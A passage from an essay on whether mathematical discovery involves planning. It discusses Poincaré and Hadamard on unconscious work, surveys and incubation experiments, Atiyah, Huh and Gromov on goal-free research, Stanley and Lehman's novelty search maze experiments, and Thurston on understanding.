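Perhaps the unconscious mind has better judgement than the conscious one, since it succeeds where the other has failed. Poincaré admits he would hate to accept this. He prefers to think that the unconscious mind forms combinations blindly and in great numbers, and that only those that stir a mathematician's feelings become conscious. These are the beautiful ones, whose parts fit together so well that the mind can take in the whole without effort while still seeing the details. He concludes that the most beautiful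 combinations are the useful ones, because such order also makes us expect a general law, which is what mathematicians are looking for.

Some of Poincaré's sudden ideas turned out to be false, but almost all of those would have been elegant if true. He took this as evidence that beauty helps unconscious ideas reach consciousness. We would also expect this pattern if mathematicians remember elegant failures longer than ugly ones.

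Poincaré sees a difficulty in his own theory. Even a very fast unconscious mind can't form every combination of ideas, and if it forms a few at random it will probably miss the good one. He answers that the earlier conscious work has narrowed the field. He pictures ideas as the hooked atoms of the Greek philosopher Epicurus, hanging motionless on a wall. When a mathematician works on a problem, she unhooks the ones she has reason to think are relevant. When she stops, they keep flying about and collide with each other and with atoms still on the wall.

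He gives no numbers, but an example shows how much this could help. Suppose a mathematician knows a thousand ideas and needs to bring the right two together. There are 499,500 possible pairs. If her work has set ten ideas in motion, and every collision must involve at least one of them, only 9,945 pairs can form, about one in fifty. If she was right about which ideas were relevant, the right pair is among them. On this view, her apparently fruitless hours of work ruled out most of the pairs.

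This explains why Poincaré insists that sudden ideas come only after days of voluntary effort. He adds that they also need conscious work afterwards, because in his experience unconscious work never produces a finished calculation, not even a multiplication, but only a starting point for one. The feeling of certainty is also unreliable, and he noticed that it often misled him about ideas that came to him half asleep in bed.

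### Choosing without forecasting

The process in this theory is more like natural selection than planning, since it consists of blind variation and a test. It has options, an evaluation and a selection, as planning does, but a consequentialist planner scores an option by what it would lead to, while Poincaré's filter responds to the combination itself. No step works out which theorems would follow from adopting the idea, or compares that future with another.

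Poincaré thinks beauty makes us expect a law, so a sense of beauty could be called a kind of forecast, but a forecast can be made without planning. A chess program can score a position by counting the pieces, and the score is a fair guide to who will win. The program plans only when it looks ahead along several lines of play and uses the score to compare the positions at the end of them. Poincaré's unconscious mind judges ideas by their beauty without looking ahead in this way. His elegant mistakes support this reading, because they arrived with a feeling of certainty, and a process that followed up the consequences of an idea would sometimes have caught the false ones.

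Poincaré sets the goal before an idea arrives, when he decides what to work on. He says that the will picks the atoms in pursuit of "a perfectly determined aim", not at random. He checks consequences only afterwards, at his desk. In between, he doesn't control which idea comes or when.

He could still use the process on purpose. A mathematician who goes for a walk because she expects it to help with her problem has predicted an outcome and acted on it, though the outcome is a change in her own mind and she doesn't know what the solution will be.

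### Hadamard's four stages

Jacques Hadamard, another leading French mathematician, turned Poincaré's story into a general theory in lectures in New York in 1943. *The Psychology of Invention in the Mathematical Field* (Hadamard, 1945) divides discovery into four stages. Preparation is conscious work on the problem. Incubation is a period away from it, and illumination is the sudden arrival of an idea. In the last stage, verification, the mathematician checks the idea, states it exactly and decides what to do with it.

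Hadamard had experienced illumination himself. Once, when a noise woke him abruptly, he immediately saw a solution he had long been looking for, in a quite different direction from any he had tried. He also found an exception to Poincaré's rule about calculations in Ferrol, a calculating prodigy who wrote that answers to difficult questions came to him before he knew how he had got them.

Hadamard thinks the last stage matters for more than catching mistakes. A sudden idea is usually vague, and what comes next can depend on its exact form. Newton found that the planets move as if the sun attracts each with a force that falls off with the square of the distance, but he had to calculate to learn that the constant in this law is the same for every planet. Otherwise he could not have argued that the same force keeps the moon in orbit and makes an apple fall. Hadamard compares such results to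 railway junctions, where the conscious mind has to choose the line. So his theory leaves room for planning at the points where one piece of work ends and another begins.

### Whom Hadamard asked

Hadamard thought poorly of the evidence others had collected. In 1902 and 1904 the psychologists Édouard Claparède and Théodore Flournoy had published a questionnaire in the journal *L'Enseignement Mathématique* with about thirty questions, some about noise and the weather. Hadamard complained that most of the replies came from people whose names nobody knew any more, and that the questionnaire included no questions about failures, which he thought only first-rate mathematicians would dare to discuss.

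Hadamard therefore relied on Poincaré, on himself, and on eminent people he could reach. He put some of his questions to Jules Drach, a French mathematician he admired, asked mathematicians in America whether they thought in words or images, and received a letter from Albert Einstein. Liljedahl (2004) writes in *Mathematical Discovery* that Hadamard also gave Poincaré his questions. This seems mistaken, since Poincaré died in 1912. Hadamard also regrets that the lecture gives so few details about the sleepless night, which suggests he never had the chance to ask Poincaré about it.

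Because Hadamard chose famous people, his evidence could miss failures. If unconscious work often led nowhere, and many ordinary mathematicians had flashes of certainty that came to nothing, he would not have heard about them. He also says that he follows Poincaré throughout the first half of his book, so his agreement with Poincaré is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Asking mathematicians again

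For *The Characteristics of Mathematical Creativity* (2004), Sriraman interviewed five mathematicians at a large university in the American Midwest to find out whether the four stages still applied. Four of them had been mathematicians for more than thirty years. Three of the five described hard work, a pause and then an idea at an odd moment. Another credited his breakthroughs to never giving up and to divine inspiration, and the fifth credited chance. Sriraman concludes that the model holds in general, but three matching accounts out of five, collected by an interviewer who set out to test the model, give it only modest support.

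One of the three recalled working on a thesis one Saturday night, sitting back, and deciding to think about the problem again, "and ping! There it was". In that story the idea came when the work resumed, not during the break. Poincaré had noticed the same thing. After a rest, he says, he might find nothing for half an hour at his desk and then suddenly have the decisive idea. He credits unconscious work during the rest, but a mathematician who comes back fresh and works for half an hour might also simply solve the problem.

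Like Hadamard, Liljedahl wanted to hear from eminent mathematicians. He emailed five of the old questions to 150 winners of major prizes and members of an American academy, and 25 replied. One question asked how much of their work they owed to "chance, insight, inspiration, or illumination", which invites answers that credit these things, though another offered "deliberate endeavour" as an alternative. The other 125 might have answered differently, since people with a good story about a flash of insight probably had more reason to reply.

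Liljedahl was struck by the role of chance in the replies, and he distinguishes two kinds. Sometimes the right combination of ideas happens to form in a person's head, much as Poincaré thought. At other times a mathematician happens to read an article or talk to someone who supplies what was missing. A respondent he calls Mark said that he rarely felt illumination except in connection with chance encounters. These had often shown him existing tools that let him return to problems he had had to leave.

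In *Mathematicians on Creativity*, Borwein, Liljedahl and Zhai print replies to the same questions in alphabetical order, among quotations from earlier mathematicians, and leave readers to draw conclusions. The book grew out of Liljedahl's project, so it isn't an independent survey. Elwyn Berlekamp had been trying for several weeks to prove that a certain game is computationally hard. Most of the insight came to him in church, during a long sermon he had stopped listening to. George Andrews remembers the turn on his drive home where he saw how a troublesome proof had to go. Joseph Doob dismissed the subject, replying that "Creative process is for the birds".

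Almost everyone who reports a sudden idea in these surveys also reports hard work before it, which agrees with Poincaré. We can't learn from the surveys how often such ideas come. Nobody asked the respondents to count the ideas they had at their desks, which are presumably less memorable than ideas that come elsewhere, such as in church.

### What a break might do

A break could help without any unconscious search. Hadamard discusses two simpler explanations. The mathematician may have been tired and recovered, or may have been stuck on a wrong approach and forgotten it. He accepts that these may explain some discoveries, especially after an interval of months, but rejects them for Poincaré's sudden ideas. He argues that a fresh mind would still have to do some new work, and Poincaré did none, since he was chatting and the idea took less than a second. Hadamard adds that if a wrong idea had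 been in the way, we ought to have noticed it, yet most often we have no idea at all. Finally, he argues that both explanations make the preparation useless or even harmful, which would leave only luck to explain the discovery.

His last two arguments are weak. A mathematician can be held back by an assumption without noticing it. Preparation can also help and harm at once, because it may teach her a great deal about the problem while tying her to a bad approach. If she forgets the approach sooner than what she has learned, a break will help. Poincaré began with a bad approach, spending his first fortnight trying to prove something false.

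The argument from suddenness shows only that the last step was quick. Hadamard himself points out that we recognise a friend's face instantly, from hundreds of features we couldn't list. Poincaré's ideas on the omnibus and on the cliff were recognitions of this kind, since each time he saw that one set of transformations was the same as another he already knew. If something brought the two sets to mind together, he could have seen the likeness immediately, without days of blindly combining ideas.

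An outside event can bring two ideas together in this way. Another of Sriraman's mathematicians told him that a colleague may say something that would have seemed very ordinary a month earlier, but "you have to be ready for it". This explains why preparation matters and why the idea comes suddenly, without assuming an unconscious search. But it requires a cue, and Poincaré mentions none at Coutances, though he may have missed or forgotten it.

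Or people may work on the problem during the break and not remember doing so. Hadamard tells of a chemist, J. Teeple, who realized after half an hour that he had been thinking about a question without being aware of it. He was so absent-minded that he was taking a second bath, having forgotten the first. One of Sriraman's mathematicians says that when he is out walking, his mind sometimes "flows back" to the problem and he thinks of something to try. Someone who remembers only the last such moment will think the idea came from nowhere.

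Psychologists have tested the effect of breaks in the laboratory. In a typical experiment, everyone works on a puzzle, some people take a break while others carry on, and both groups get the same total working time. In *Does Incubation Enhance Problem Solving?*, Sio and Ormerod (2009) combined 117 studies with mixed results and found that breaks improved performance by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. This means the average person who takes a break does better than about 61% of those who don't, which is a real advantage but much less dramatic than Poincaré's experience.

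Breaks helped more with tasks that call for many different ideas, such as listing uses for a brick, than with word and picture puzzles that have one answer. They also helped more when people had worked on the problem for longer beforehand. Poincaré would expect this effect of longer work, but so would someone who thinks breaks help people forget failed approaches, because people who have worked for longer may be more firmly stuck.

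Breaks helped less when people spent them on demanding work. This is a problem for the idea that breaks help people forget a wrong approach, since a demanding task should be especially good at making them forget it. The result suggests that something useful happens during a break and requires spare mental capacity. Unconsciously combining ideas might require it, but so would consciously continuing to think about the puzzle.

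Some psychologists have made a bolder claim, that the unconscious weighs up options better than conscious thought does. In 2006 Ap Dijksterhuis and his colleagues reported that people choosing between complicated options, such as cars with a dozen features each, chose better if a puzzle distracted them than if they thought the choice over. In 2015 Mark Nieuwenstein and his colleagues found no such advantage in a similar experiment with 399 people, and their review of earlier studies showed that the positive results came from small samples. Choosing a car is not much like finding a proof, so this doesn't refute Poincaré, but it leaves the bolder claim with little experimental support.

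It is hard to say how much we can learn about research from these experiments, because their breaks usually last minutes, while Poincaré's lasted days or longer. Hadamard had already objected to Catherine Patrick's study of people writing poems on similar grounds, saying that a session of hardly more than twenty minutes had nothing to do with what he and Poincaré meant by incubation. We don't need to decide between the explanations to answer the planning question. Poincaré did not choose the omnibus idea by predicting where it would lead, whether it came from an unconscious search, a recovered memory or something he saw out of the corner of his eye.

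### Thinking aside

Hadamard has another reason for doubting that discovery depends on focusing on the goal. He compares a mathematician's ideas to shot from a hunting cartridge. If the shot scatters too widely, aiming is pointless, and if it scatters too little, the hunter is likely to miss narrowly. He quotes the psychologist Paul Souriau, who said that to invent one must "think aside".

He illustrates this with his own failures. Early in his career he found a formula but held off publishing it until he could deduce something important from it. Like many others in his field, he was then thinking only about the proof of the famous Picard theorem. Four years later he proved one of his chief results by a much more complicated route, and he saw that it followed immediately from the formula only when the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen published the same formula. He also noticed that the equation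 for the propagation of light stays the same under certain transformations that mix space and time. Einstein's theory of relativity rests on these transformations, but Hadamard had remarked that they obviously had no physical meaning.

These failures show that a mathematician who judges every idea by whether it serves the present goal will discard ideas that serve a different one. Hadamard doesn't recommend wandering, however. He reports missing a beautiful result in a geometry problem because he hadn't followed his main idea far enough. He advises mathematicians to keep in touch with several branches of mathematics, and to put a problem aside when they are stuck and return to it some months later.

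Hadamard is most doubtful about forecasts when he discusses choosing what to work on. He thinks this choice so important that when students asked him for a research topic, he gave them one but privately, and provisionally, judged them second rate. He says a mathematician usually can't know what a result will lead to, and the only guide he sees is the sense of beauty that Poincaré described, which in this choice operates consciously. In 1893 Hadamard answered an algebra question that interested him, with no use for it in mind, and the answer turned out to be essential to a theory that the Swedish mathematician Ivar Fredholm published in 1900. When the physicist Pierre Duhem asked what another of his results applied to, Hadamard couldn't tell him. Duhem compared him to a painter who paints a landscape in his studio and then goes for a walk to find one that matches it. That result did later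 turn out to have applications.

Hadamard picks examples in which a beautiful result proved useful and doesn't count the beautiful results that nobody ever used, so we can't tell from his examples how good a guide beauty is. But he does expect something when he chooses a problem. He says we feel that its solution will be of some value for science, without knowing what the value will be. He is estimating how good an outcome will be without predicting the outcome, whereas a planner in the strict sense would need to do both.

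## Research without a fixed target: Atiyah, Huh, and Stanley and Lehman

Hadamard chose problems whose solutions he felt would be worth having, and then tried to solve them. Some very successful mathematicians say they don't choose problems at all, but read, talk to people and follow whatever interests them, and find theorems that way. If the best research goes like this, mathematicians may not be planning even when they decide what to work on, the stage at which they look furthest ahead in Gowers's account.

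### Atiyah's mathematical waters

Michael Atiyah was a British geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1966. In *An Interview With Michael Atiyah* (Minio, 1984), Minio asks him how he selects a problem, and Atiyah replies that the question presupposes an answer. He says some people may sit down to solve a certain problem, but he just moves around "in the mathematical waters", curious and talking to people, until something emerges that he can follow up. He says he has practically never started with an idea of where he was going, and never with a particular goal "except the goal of understanding mathematics".

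Minio asks whether K-theory came about in this way. K-theory, which Atiyah helped create, is a method of studying a shape through families of vector spaces attached to its points. In the longer text of the interview, which a Czech journal printed as *Rozhovor s Michaelem Atiyahem* (Minio, 1986), he says that it was more or less an accident. He was interested in Alexander Grothendieck's work in algebraic geometry. When he went to Bonn, he wanted to learn some topology and became interested in some topological questions that Ioan James was studying. Grothendieck's formulas turned out to explain some of them. Atiyah also knew Raoul Bott, and found that a theorem of Bott's helped with other interesting problems. All this seemed to need a common formalism, so he worked one out.

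Atiyah also argues that nobody can develop completely new ideas by predicting them. A planner can only compare options that she can describe, so before K-theory existed, no plan could have included using it. She could still have planned to learn some topology in the hope that it would be useful, but without knowing what she would find.

Atiyah doesn't claim that everyone should work like this. He says some people devote a large part of their lives to one fundamental problem, such as the classification of finite simple groups (the building blocks of all finite symmetry groups). He never did, partly because it is a tremendous gamble and partly because a direct attack requires great technical skill, which he thought he lacked. In giving these reasons, he is predicting how each way of working would turn out for him. Similarly, he talks to many different people because the really interesting ideas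 often come when somebody happens to mention just what he needs, and more conversations make such accidents more likely. He seems to have planned his way of working without planning particular discoveries.

Atiyah sometimes had a target. He told the EMS Newsletter (2016) that his first paper, published when he was a second-year undergraduate, came from "a nice problem in classical geometry" he met around the time of a lecture course. He also recalled choosing W. V. D. Hodge as his doctoral supervisor as a very important decision, because Hodge represented a more modern kind of geometry than the one Atiyah already enjoyed.

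### Huh and the problem of the coloured graph

June Huh, who won the Fields Medal in 2022, goes further than Atiyah. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Dropped Out to Become a Poet* (2022), he finds that setting himself a specific goal never works, even for something he enjoys. He does about three hours of focused work a day and has little control over what he focuses on. For a few months in 2019 he felt an urge to reread novels and Marcus Aurelius, and did no mathematics. He thinks that intention and willpower are "highly overrated".

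His first famous result was a proof of Read's conjecture, which is about colouring networks of points and lines so that no two joined points have the same colour. For four points joined in a square, there are q⁴ − 4q³ + 6q² − 3q ways to do this with q colours, which gives 2 ways with two colours and 18 with three. Every network has a formula like this. If we ignore the minus signs, the coefficients here are 1, 4, 6 and 3, which rise and then fall. Read conjectured that the coefficients never fall and then rise again, whatever the network. Mathematicians also suspected something stronger, that the square of each coefficient is at least the product of its two neighbours. Here 4² is more than 1 × 6, and 6² is more than 4 × 3.

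The conjecture had been open for forty years when Huh proved it as a beginning graduate student. In his sixth year at university in Seoul, he had taken a class by Heisuke Hironaka that was meant to be an introduction to algebraic geometry. Hironaka instead lectured on his own research into singularities, the points where a shape has a corner or crosses itself. After a few weeks, five of about 200 students were left, including Huh. He learned that certain shapes have lists of numbers attached to them that always satisfy the stronger rule. He later found a way to build, from any network, a shape whose numbers are the network's coefficients.

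Huh's wandering supplied the tool he needed to prove Read's conjecture, since someone planning to prove it would hardly have begun with Hironaka's class. But once he had the tool, he looked for a shape with an exact property, much as Gowers's solver looks for a number N that none of 2, 3, …, n divides. The tool also came from someone with a specific goal, since Hironaka had won his Fields Medal for resolving singularities. Atiyah gives this as another example of a problem that people devote much of their lives to.

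Huh's later work also combined a known target with guesswork. With Karim Adiprasito and Eric Katz, he extended the result to matroids, more general structures that mostly don't come from a shape. They therefore had to write down directly an algebraic object that would normally come from one. Huh enjoyed this part because it had "no clearly defined goal" and he could only guess. He presumably means that he didn't know what the object should look like, since all three knew which conjecture it was for.

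### Gromov's bug on a leaf

The geometer Misha Gromov thinks that all deep learning happens without a goal. In *Memorandum Ergo* (2016), he argues that a learning mechanism general enough for both a mother tongue and higher mathematics can't depend on goals, because each goal is specific. You may take up chess to impress your friends, but the process in your brain that learns chess doesn't involve that purpose. His main example is a small child, who learns to speak without instruction or reward.

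Interest drives such a learner, and Gromov describes it as a balance between novelty and control. A row of identical dots is dull because there is nothing to predict, and a random row is dull because we can't predict it. A row with a pattern we partly understand is interesting.

He imagines a bug on a leaf that can sense only whether the spot under it is green or brown. In the middle of the leaf, the bug soon predicts green every time and gets bored. When it reaches the edge, it is surprised and tries to stay there, and it learns that moving to one side gives green and moving to the other gives brown. The edge also gives it a much shorter description of the leaf. On a screen a thousand pixels wide, recording the colour of every pixel takes about a million bits, while tracing the outline takes roughly ten thousand. When the edge becomes dull too, the bug follows it to the tip or the stem,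 and so learns the leaf's shape without trying to.

Gromov also compares a hunter, who cares where a thrown stone lands, with a physicist, who cares about the law that connects any throw with its landing place. There are endless targets but few laws. On this view, a mathematician who follows her interest learns things that are useful for many targets, including some that nobody has thought of yet.

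This is a conjecture, and Gromov offers no experiment to support it. It also doesn't eliminate goals entirely. He builds on work with robots that adjust their behaviour to improve their own predictions, a connection Portegies (2018) also discusses in *Ergo learning*. If such a robot forecast how much it would learn from each possible move and chose the one that would teach it the most, it would be a consequentialist planner whose desired outcome is knowledge. Gromov's bug instead mostly repeats the moves that took it somewhere interesting before, which is closer to habit.

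### Steps that don't look like progress

The computer scientists Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that having an objective does harm when people pursue very ambitious results. The first computers used vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes weren't thinking about computers. Someone who wanted a computer before the tubes existed would have had no reason to work on them. Stanley and Lehman think the steps toward a distant result rarely resemble it.

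A distant goal does harm when people measure their progress by it. A person with such a goal has to decide which of today's steps bring her nearer to it, and she will naturally favor results that resemble it. If the necessary steps look nothing like the goal, she will reject them and choose others that lead nowhere. The finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull, is a small example, because you have to push your fingers further in before you can get them out. Computer scientists call a problem deceptive when moving toward the goal leads away from the solution.

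Stanley and Lehman advise collecting steps that are new or interesting in themselves, without asking where they lead. The advice came from an experiment with simulated robots.

### A search that ignores its goal

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, wanted a robot that could find its way through a maze. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and a rough compass pointing to the exit, and a small neural network turned these signals into movement. They didn't write the network themselves but evolved it, with a method called novelty search:

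1. Make a population of 250 robots with small, simple networks.
2. Let each robot run for a fixed time and record where it stops.
3. Give each robot a score for how unusual its stopping place is.
4. If the score is high enough, store the place in a permanent archive.
5. Breed new robots from the high scorers, with random changes that sometimes make a network larger.
6. Repeat until some robot happens to stop within five units of the exit.

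The score in step 3 is the average distance from a robot's stopping place x to its k nearest neighbours μ₁, …, μₖ, among both the current robots and the archive:

ρ(x) = (dist(x, μ₁) + … + dist(x, μₖ)) / k

For the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the square of the ordinary distance. With k = 3, a robot that stops 1, 2 and 2 units from its nearest neighbours scores (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. A robot that gets into an empty corridor, with neighbours 10, 10 and 20 units away, scores 200 and has many more descendants. The score doesn't depend on the position of the exit.

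For comparison, they ran the same program with a score that was higher the nearer the robot stopped to the exit, and again with random scores. In a maze of medium difficulty, novelty search and the closeness score both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and the closeness score about 56,000. The harder maze had dead ends close to the exit, and a robot had to move well away from the exit to get round them. In that maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 runs out of 40, the closeness score in 3 and random scores in 4.

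They got a similar result with a simulated two-legged robot. Robots scored on distance travelled walked 2.88 metres on average in fifteen seconds, while robots scored only on moving differently from earlier ones walked 4.04 metres. At first a robot can do something new by falling over in a new way, but when the simple ways of falling run out, it has to stay upright for a while.

These results count against pursuing a goal by preferring whatever currently looks closest to it. The General Problem Solver worked that way, and had trouble with puzzles that require a step away from the goal. The experiment doesn't count against lookahead, because a program with a map could have detected that the corridor was a dead end and gone around it. Stanley and Lehman could answer that nobody has a map to an ambitious goal. That is fair for most famous conjectures, but mathematicians often have part of a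 map, as Huh did when he knew exactly which numbers his shape had to produce.

Lehman and Stanley warn readers not to conclude that novelty search is better than searching toward an objective. Novelty search does not tend to improve a solution once it has found one, so they suggest using it to find rough solutions and then using objective-based search to refine them.

### Wick's two levels

Brett Wick, a mathematician at Washington University in St. Louis, has tried to apply the book to his own research. In *Navigating the Tension*, he says that he collaborates with many people on projects with clear problems, which very often lead to publications. He also explores hard problems with new ideas, which sometimes gives beautiful results and sometimes nothing. He wouldn't give up either kind of work, because the collaborations leave him room to take risks and the exploration suggests new projects.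 He also points out that funders want milestones, and that researchers can't tell them "I'm going to explore interesting things and maybe something will happen."

Wick finds it hard to let a problem rest, because it feels like giving up and he worries he will lose his train of thought. Atiyah and Huh don't mention this drawback of undirected work in their interviews.

Wick's historical example supports the book less well than he suggests. The prime number theorem says roughly how many primes there are up to a given size. Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin proved it in 1896 using complex analysis, which seems to have little to do with whole numbers. Wick presents this as the reward of exploring a rich landscape. But Bernhard Riemann had explained in 1859 how the primes are connected to the function the two men studied, so they had good reason to expect complex analysis to help.

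### Wanderers nobody interviews

Quanta interviewed Huh because he had won a Fields Medal, and Minio interviewed Atiyah because he was already famous. A mathematician who worked for thirty years without a fixed target and found nothing doesn't get interviewed. Suppose that out of a thousand mathematicians without fixed targets, ten make great discoveries and the rest produce little, while out of a thousand with fixed targets, five make great discoveries and the rest produce steady, useful work. Readers of interviews will meet twice as many from the first group and may conclude that working without a target is better, though for most people it would be worse.

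Stanley and Lehman can reply that they were writing about greatness, so the ten are what matter. Their advice is reasonable for a funder who can support a thousand people and needs only a few to succeed, but less so for one student with one career. They can also point to the maze, where they counted every run, including the failures. Wick's reports of explorations that led nowhere are at least some evidence from outside the prize lists. None of this establishes the real proportions among mathematicians, and interviews with winners can't.

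### Mathematics without walls

The maze's outer walls limited where a robot could stop, so a search for new stopping places was bound to come near the exit eventually. Lehman and Stanley tested how much this mattered by removing two of the walls, so that robots could leave the maze for the empty space outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs. A robot could score well just by stopping at a new spot outside, without learning anything about the maze.

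There are many true mathematical statements that nobody has ever written down. Anyone can produce one by multiplying two long numbers, and a mathematician who wanted only novelty could spend her life doing this.

Lehman and Stanley observe that the closeness score did no better without the walls, succeeding in 2 runs out of 100, which is not a significant difference. Novelty search lost its advantage in this test, but the result doesn't support aiming at the exit. They also deny that a large space of possible behaviours always defeats novelty search. When they compared the robots' whole routes, recorded at 200 moments, instead of only their stopping places, robots could differ in vastly more ways, yet novelty search still solved the hard maze about as quickly. They think this is because the networks start small, so robots tend to try simple behaviour before chaotic behaviour.

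To handle open spaces, Stanley and Lehman require every candidate to meet a minimal criterion before its novelty counts. They compare this to natural evolution, in which organisms can live in very different ways as long as they reproduce. Gromov's idea of interest would also exclude the long multiplications, since anyone who can multiply already knows how they will go. But he happily admits that the same drive leads people to compose "utterly useless chess problems".

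Atiyah has a stricter criterion. In the Minio interview he says that we can roughly judge how important a piece of mathematics is by how strongly it is connected with other areas. He complains about people who build whole branches from axioms and can't say how those branches relate to anything else. This criterion limits which directions are worth pursuing, but mathematicians have to judge for themselves where the limits are.

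### Taste as a hidden guide

Perhaps Atiyah and Huh only seem to wander, and they follow a trained taste without noticing it. Huh's colleagues give some reason to think so. Mircea Mustaţă, his doctoral adviser, remembers that Huh arrived with a program in mind and ideas about how to pursue it. Matthew Baker, a mathematician at Georgia Tech, says that Huh still follows the vision he had as a graduate student. After Huh and two collaborators finished a 50-page proof, he persuaded them to look for a nicer one, and they spent two more years on it. Huh reports that no goal guides him, but he usually can't trace how his ideas come to him, so he may not notice what guides him.

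Taste can also enter an algorithm unnoticed. Somebody has to decide what counts as different, and Lehman and Stanley chose the robot's stopping place in a problem where the goal was to reach a particular place. When they divided the maze into just sixteen squares and ignored differences within a square, the search took about three times as long but still worked. But when they counted two robots as different only if they stopped at different distances from the exit, it succeeded in just 11 of 40 runs. *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”*, a critical post on the blog of the software company Atomic Object, also objects that a person still has to notice that the robot has got out of the maze.

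Stanley and Lehman can accept all of this, since they tell people to follow what is interesting, not to act at random. Another of Stanley's experiments depends on taste. On a website called Picbreeder, visitors with no final picture in mind bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. According to *NOVELEAT*, a piece of student coursework, Stanley and Brian Woolley then tried to recreate the finished pictures with an evolutionary algorithm that rewarded resemblance to them. It couldn't produce anything as sophisticated, so the visitors' choices had worked better than selecting for resemblance to a target.

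The view survives the objection in a more modest form. Research can proceed without a target, but it apparently still requires some way of judging ideas. That judgment may, like Poincaré's sense of beauty, depend only on the ideas at hand and involve no forecast. But a mathematician's taste comes from years of seeing which ideas led somewhere, so it may contain a good deal of information about where new ideas will lead, even if she never uses it to make forecasts.

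### Telling judgement from wandering

We could call a mathematician's exploration undirected if she is interested only in what is new or surprising to her, and guided by trained judgement if she has also come to favour the kinds of idea that tend to lead to theorems. The two probably feel the same to her, so asking her won't tell us which it is.

A mathematician could test whether her judgement guides her research by rating how interesting each idea seems on the day she has it. Years later, somebody could compare the ratings with what came of the ideas. If the ideas she rated highly led to theorems more often than others that were equally new to her, her judgement was guiding her. The record would have to include every idea she dropped. When Lehman and Stanley plotted where their robots stopped in a maze, novelty search had spread them fairly evenly, while scoring robots by their closeness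 to the goal had crowded them around the dead ends. Her research would look like wandering if her abandoned ideas were similarly spread over everything she had come across, rather than bunched around a few themes.

Another test would be to move her to an unfamiliar field. Curiosity should do well there because almost everything is new, while judgement trained elsewhere should be less reliable for a time. It is hard to say whether curiosity or training deserves the credit for Huh's early success. He solved a famous problem about networks soon after starting his doctorate, but he did it by recognising something from Hironaka's class.

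## Understanding as the aim of research: Thurston and Grothendieck

Atiyah said that he had never started with a particular goal, except that of understanding mathematics. William Thurston, an American geometer who won the Fields Medal in 1982, believed that mathematicians produce understanding, and that theorems are only part of how they produce it. If he was right, a mathematician who drifts from one theorem to another may have had an aim all along, which raises the question of whether she can plan for it.

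### Thurston's question

In 1993 Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn argued in an article that mathematicians should keep speculation separate from rigorous proof. They cited some of Thurston's work as an example of what goes wrong when the two are mixed. Thurston (1993) replied in *On proof and progress in mathematics* by questioning their assumptions. He says that to start by asking how mathematicians prove theorems is to assume that there is one settled practice of proof and that progress consists of theorems. He asks instead how mathematicians "advance human understanding of mathematics".

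One of Thurston's examples is the theorem that four colours are enough for any map. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a huge computer calculation, and the proof caused controversy. Thurston thinks the controversy arose mainly because people wanted a proof they could understand, as well as the knowledge that the theorem is true, and that it had little to do with doubts about the theorem. He compares them to people new to computers who print out the first 10,000 primes and then find they didn't really want the list.

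To explain what he means by understanding, Thurston lists ways to think about the derivative of a function. The table applies the first seven to x² at x = 3, where the derivative is 6.

| Way of thinking | What it gives for x² at 3 |
|---|---|
| Infinitesimal | If x grows by an infinitely small dx, x² grows by 6dx, ignoring the far smaller (dx)² |
| Symbolic | A rule turns x² into 2x, and 2 × 3 = 6 |
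| Logical | For every ε there is a δ such that, if x changes by less than δ (but not by 0), the ratio of the changes is within ε of 6 |
| Geometric | The line that touches the curve at x = 3 has slope 6 |
| Rate | Something that has gone t² metres after t seconds is moving at 6 metres a second when t = 3 |
| Approximation | Near 3, the straight-line formula closest to x² is 9 + 6(x − 3) |
| Microscopic | Under stronger and stronger magnification, the curve looks like a straight line of slope 6 |

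Every row gives the same number, but the rows are useful for different things. The symbolic rule is the quickest way to calculate. The approximation is the easiest to generalise, because it still makes sense for the height of a hillside, which depends on two coordinates and has no single slope. Thurston remembers spending a lot of time on each idea and on reconciling it with the others. He sees no reason for the list to stop. His number 37 involves a "flat connection", and few people who know only the first seven would recognise it as a derivative.

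### One field that emptied and one that grew

Thurston first worked on foliations, which divide a space into layers that fit together smoothly, like the pages of a closed book. Many geometers were interested in them when he was a graduate student, and he quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that settles which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and soon he left the subject too.

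Thurston blames two things for mathematicians leaving foliation theory, which he doesn't believe had run out of good questions. First, he wrote for readers who shared his background, though few did in such a young subject, and he scattered cryptic hints, such as that a certain quantity measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. Second, he assumed that people wanted answers, but they also wanted to understand the subject for themselves and get credit for proving theorems.

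He then turned to three-dimensional manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary space near any point but may close up on themselves. He came to believe that every such space can be cut into pieces that each have one of a few standard geometries, a claim that became known as the geometrization conjecture. One of these geometries is the three-dimensional version of the non-Euclidean geometry that Poincaré recognised on the omnibus. Two or three years later, Thurston proved the conjecture for a large class of spaces called Haken manifolds. Most topologists then thought of non-Euclidean geometry as an obscure side branch, so hardly anyone could follow him. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain some parts of the proof to the topologists in two minutes but needed an hour's lecture to prepare the analysts, and for other parts the reverse was true.

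This time he put most of his effort into teaching people the background. He sent course notes to about 1,200 people every couple of months. He was slow to publish proofs he already knew, which left room for others to find proofs and get the credit. Quite a few mathematicians learned to work with his ideas, and some found new proofs of his theorem. Thurston says he thinks he avoided the two worst outcomes. One was keeping his discoveries to himself, perhaps in the hope of proving the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about these spaces. The other was presenting a theory that stood up to criticism but that nobody else could use.

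The second episode looks like consequentialist planning. Thurston had several options, and he knew from his experience with foliations what one of them would probably lead to. He preferred a thriving subject to more theorems under his own name. The outcome he wanted was also a state of the world, since it consisted of what other people knew and worked on. His essay is therefore poor support for the idea that good mathematicians simply wander.

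However, he wrote it more than a decade after these events to defend himself against critics who thought he had claimed results before proving them in print, and a deliberate policy is a better defence than a backlog. He also says that he acted partly "in response to social pressures", and he doesn't say when he first thought of the two worst outcomes. We can be surer that he behaved differently the second time than that he compared the alternatives in advance. We also can't be sure that his new approach made the difference, because the second subject might have attracted more people anyway.

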